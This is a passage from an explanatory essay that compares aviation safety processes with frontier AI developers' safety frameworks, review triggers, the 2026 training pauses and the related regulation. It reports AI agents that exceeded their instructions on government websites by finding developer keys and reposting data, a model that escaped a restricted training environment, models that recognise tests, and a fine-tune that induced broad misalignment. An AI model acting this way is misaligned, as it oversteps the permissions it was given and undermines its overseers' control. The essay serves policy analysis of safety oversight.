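All these methods depend on knowing what the product is for. When tests of the autopilot showed that the aircraft pitched too much in turbulence, the team cut the permitted altitude deviation from 100 feet to 50 in the same sprint. They could express safe behaviour as a number because everyone agreed on what the function should do. A general-purpose model has no such narrow function. Feakins and colleagues note that some proposals for AI safety cases count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether this means a badly specified goal is a hazard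 only once the damage reaches that level.

The methods also depend on tracing requirements to code. In aviation, developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Researchers have found internal patterns that contribute to misbehaviour in AI models, but nobody can identify the parameters that implement "do not flatter the user" and show that none are missing. SafeScrum depends on safety requirements staying fairly stable while features change, but training can give a frontier model new abilities, and with them new hazards that no requirement covers.

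The third difference is the outside certifier. The aviation authority could demand more visits and refuse to certify the software, but no comparable body has to certify a frontier model before its release. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop among the gaps in regulation.

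SafeScrum works partly because people outside the team do the system-level analysis and give the final approval. An AI company that copied only the sprints and the safety backlog would leave out much of what makes the method safe.

### Safety cases for AI models

Supporters of safety cases for AI reply that developers can fill these gaps by specifying how they will deploy a model, basing the safety argument on tests and safeguards instead of individual lines of code, and letting outsiders review it. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues welcome the effort but point out that AI still lacks the established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive safety requirements.

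In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late, though pretraining happens before reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It has published initial guidelines and is still working on a framework.

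Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already looks much like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models makes eight main claims, two of them divided into supporting claims, and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Another is that the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

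The overall risk depends on both claims. Suppose, for example, that the first means a 2% probability that such misalignment exists, and the second means a 60% chance that the safeguards would prevent the catastrophe. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people the catastrophe would harm, and those people have no part in the decision. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators and users, as well as developers, should help decide how much risk to accept.

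Outside review has begun but has little force. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. That doesn't mean the risk was high. But an aviation authority that found the safety case for a flight-control system inadequate could withhold certification, while METR could only publish its opinion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request such reviews, but the Trust had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report.

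## Reviews triggered by capability, compute or time

Microsoft schedules security duties by sprint and by calendar, but a change in the product can also trigger a review. The clinic could review its booking app when the app first stores diagnoses, when the number of patients triples, or when six months have passed. Frontier developers use similar triggers for models. A capability trigger starts a review when a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A compute trigger starts one when the computation used to develop a model has grown by a set factor. A time trigger starts one on a set date, whether or not the model has changed.

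Developers publish these triggers in safety frameworks, their policies on which capabilities call for which tests, safeguards or stops.

### How often each trigger fires

The first safety frameworks relied heavily on compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both increases it ninefold. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, set the factor at two. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, set it at six and added a test for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

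A compute trigger needs a safety margin, because a model that passes its tests just below a dangerous level may cross that level before the next tests. Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from that level, so that a review after fourfold growth would come in time. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish this margin and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin.

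A compute trigger fires more often when progress is faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of ordinary progress in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold, because two years of growth (9 × 9) would fit into one. At a steady pace, the months between reviews equal 12 × ln(factor) / ln(yearly growth), where "factor" is the increase in effective compute that triggers a review and ln is the natural logarithm.

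| Review after growth of | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A review every six months would let effective compute grow threefold between reviews at the slower pace and ninefold at the faster one. The best argument for compute triggers is that they make reviews more frequent when progress speeds up, without anyone having to agree on a new schedule.

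Compute-based triggers can miss some important changes because those changes need very little computation. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 training examples, far too few to double the model's training compute. Better tools around a model can also make it more dangerous without any further training.

A time trigger will eventually catch such changes, but it can lead to rushed work. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company explained that the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The reason is fair, since a hurried test can underestimate a model, but the extension was much longer than the delay and doubled the time allowed between full rounds of tests.

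Capability triggers base reviews on what a model can do, which is what matters. But a company can only find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by testing it. It therefore needs routine tests to know when to begin a full review, and these tests amount to a smaller review in every cycle.

### OpenAI's quick tests and deep dives

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework divides capability evaluations into two types. OpenAI can run automated "scalable evaluations" often because they take few resources. Each has an indicator threshold, a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. "Deep dives" are slower and rely more on people. Experts may try to misuse the model, outside evaluators may examine it, or researchers may run a laboratory study to measure how much the model helps with biological work. The company's Safety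 Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

The division suits short cycles because a team can run the automated tests after every round of post-training and use the experts' time only where it seems necessary.

If a deep dive happens only after a quick test flags a model, it can't catch models that the quick test wrongly clears. If the quick test flags 80% of the models that have crossed a threshold and the deep dive confirms 95% of those, together they catch 76%, and even a perfect deep dive would catch only 80%. OpenAI should therefore set its indicator thresholds low, accept that many deep dives will find nothing, and carry out some deep dives without waiting for a flag.

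OpenAI still seems to split its testing into the same two kinds. It was applying the framework's thresholds in August 2026, and there is no public sign that it has dropped either kind of test. But it has been less clear who organises the deep dives since the company dissolved its Preparedness team.

### The three frameworks compared

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its newest policy. The table compares it with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

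| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | Three to six months have passed, or a model is significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed | The company plans to deploy a new frontier model or significantly changes how it deploys an existing one | Regular early-warning tests suggest a model is near a "critical capability level" |
| Evidence | A Risk Report on capabilities, behaviour, safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Automated tests, deep dives, and a report on safeguards | A safety case |
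| Consequence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, with no automatic stop | "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and "Critical" capability needs them during development | A governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release |

Anthropic's policy is the furthest from a review per release, because its Risk Reports are published on a calendar schedule. Anthropic also commits to analysing an individual model outside this schedule if it publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or if a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For an internal model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after recognising the greater risk, and staff may be using the model during that time.

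The next Risk Report must then explain how Anthropic decided to deploy such a model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Much like a sprint retrospective, this is a good way to learn, but it can't prevent harm from the decision being reviewed. Anthropic also has an earlier review process, before internal deployment, which its August 2026 Risk Report covers in one section.

The other companies also review some internal uses in advance. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. OpenAI now lists alignment tests and close monitoring among its safeguards for internal deployment. The two approaches would catch different problems. For example, a model well below every capability threshold would not need a safety case at Google DeepMind, but an alignment test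 might still reveal that it ignores instructions.

#### When AI speeds up its own development

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it can be to apply a capability trigger. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic would compare the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.

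The evaluation group METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff in the autumn of 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed help from AI explained much of this.

That is not quite the measurement the threshold uses, though it sounds similar. Well-specified tasks are only part of a model's abilities, so overall progress may have sped up less. AI was probably already helping a year earlier, though, in which case the acceleration compared with unaided progress would be larger. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether METR's estimate shows that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk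 inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, states that the company had activated part of its policy by 19 November.

Once this threshold is crossed, the policy's firmest requirement is an outside review of any Risk Report whose public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

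A threshold is easiest to believe in when it has changed what a company did. Four events in 2026 allow some comparison.

| Month | What stopped or slowed | Trigger | Who decided | Part played by a written threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Wide release of GPT-5.6 | Government worries about cybersecurity | The US government asked OpenAI | None that is public |
| August | Some work on OpenAI's Astra model, and some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Substantial, but not alone |
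| September | Training of OpenAI's latest models | Agents that exceeded their instructions or escaped a test environment | OpenAI | None apparent |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A decision to require better security and alignment | Anthropic | None cited |

#### June: a request from the government

The June request came from outside any company's framework. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces it to conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity policy and one for science and technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period.

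Approving customers one at a time can keep a model away from criminals for a while, but it does little to limit what the model itself might do once an approved customer runs it. The government also seems to have published no threshold, so other developers could not know whether they would get the same request for their next model or what evidence would satisfy the officials.

#### August: the clearest test of a threshold

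*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026).

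OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face incident and separate, preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened its research environments. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued.

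This is the best evidence so far that a written threshold can affect development. OpenAI acted on early signs without waiting for proof, which is how a threshold for dangerous capabilities should work. If a model has Critical capability, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's partial halt was consistent with the framework because the company hadn't confirmed that Astra had Critical capability. It isn't possible to tell what the threshold would have achieved alone, because the break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to improve its security.

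OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the activity it watches, according to a Yicai report, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Altman still expected a new model soon but thought the pause would affect later releases. Some people responding to the announcement asked what evidence outsiders would get that the new safeguards worked. Others suspected that a "safety pause" could be used to explain away a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that this happened here, but the two cases would look much the same from outside.

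#### September: stopped by incidents

OpenAI announced its September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the cases. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. They don't appear to have disclosed anything private.

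TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to another event, on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment.

A capability threshold was of little use in this case, because reposting a public document takes no special ability. The problem was that the agents did it without permission. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as AI develops. An incident can therefore trigger a review, just as a date or a test score can. An incident is hard to dispute, but the review it triggers comes only after something has gone wrong.

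The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later was different again, because researchers had poor alignment results before the release.

#### November: Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Amodei writes that the company had decided to hold its next models to "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training them. It therefore moved pretraining from November to January. Neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision.

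The paragraph about the six weeks concerns pretraining, which a company can postpone while it continues to improve and sell its existing models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in general release.

The timing is good because the training data is still easy to change before pretraining. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, with more than 100 others to follow.

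Amodei doesn't tie Anthropic's six-week delay to a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the announcement doesn't define the higher standard. ABC News reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Without a published standard, outsiders can't judge whether an extension is needed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. That is plausible, but it would be better if an outside evaluator confirmed how the company had planned to use its chips.

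Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, especially amid rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough, but the rise counts against the argument that a listed company can't wait six weeks.

### Why critics distrust the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a narrower commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

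The change angered people who had relied on the earlier wording. In a discussion under *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees contrasting the policy with vaguer promises and calling it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

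Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on what competitors do during a pause. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one share the market equally. The risk of catastrophe would be 2% if everyone used the careful developer's models and 6% if everyone used the careless one's. If each developer contributes risk in proportion to its market share, the overall risk is 4%. If the careful developer stops and its rival takes over the market, the risk rises to 6%. But if losing its main competitor lets the rival slow down and cut its risk to 3%, the overall risk is lower than before the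 pause. Anthropic's reasoning holds only if the rival's risk would stay above 4%.

Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" makes this harder to settle. He argues that Anthropic's good practices pressure competitors to improve, and accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. If other companies copy Anthropic's safeguards, they might also copy a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to give the United States time to seek an agreement with China, and would resume only if negotiations failed.

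Anthropic's policy includes commitments that depend on what competitors do, and the company clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The November delay shows that it will sometimes use this freedom. But Anthropic can also choose not to pause, and the old commitment was valuable because it was supposed to apply even when pausing was inconvenient.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly and keeps its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

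#### Revisions one after another

Critics can also point to how often the details change. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. During that period, the policy changed more often than the company had to publish the Risk Reports it governs. Revisions included clarifying the threshold for AI research and adding one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

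Some changes to safety standards have come at convenient times for the developer. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed the requirement that its ASL-3 security standard protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under that standard.

But a threshold should be replaced with a better one if the people applying it can no longer tell whether a model has crossed it. In early February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It warned that ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like.

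Some of the April revisions made the company's obligations easier to check. The earlier text, for example, could mean either that researchers became twice as productive or that AI progress became twice as fast, and doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

A company could revise its thresholds without making people suspicious by testing its next model against both the old and new thresholds and publishing both results. If the model passed only the new ones, readers would know the revision had changed the result and could look closely at the reasons for it. The company could also promise not to apply a weaker threshold to any model already in training.

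Anthropic's safety goals have changed in status too. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public targets with dates, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company calls them "no hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) still reports that the company met one on 6 October 2026, ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that at least matched the combined efforts of outside hackers in its reward programme. Like a sprint goal, a dated target gives a team something definite to complete, but missing it doesn't delay a model.

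### What the law requires

Laws now set some of the dates that developers used to choose for themselves. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm to society from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached.

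The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
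|---|---|---|
| Review the safety framework | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| Report on a new model | A Model Report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release | A public transparency report by the time of release |
| Review between releases | Lighter tests at trigger points the developer has set, and an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions | A summary of risk assessments for internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
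| Report a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The Code makes a similar split between quick tests and deep dives, requiring a full assessment before release and lighter tests along the way. It suggests time, training compute and stages of development as trigger points, and the developer chooses among them. A company could probably meet the requirement for lighter tests by running a short automated test after every round of post-training, as long as it had explained the schedule in its framework.

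SB 53 goes further on internal use by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Quarterly summaries would be too slow for something like the Hugging Face break-in, which took days. The deadlines for reporting incidents wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice it sooner, because they start only when a developer learns of an incident.

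Signatories to the Code agree not to proceed with a model unless they have found its systemic risks acceptable, though they write the criteria for this themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can relax a threshold before a model reaches it without violating the law.

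The law doesn't necessarily apply to the best-known promises. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and that it handles legal requirements, such as those of SB 53, in separate compliance documents. Someone who wants to know what Anthropic is legally required to do has to read those documents as well.
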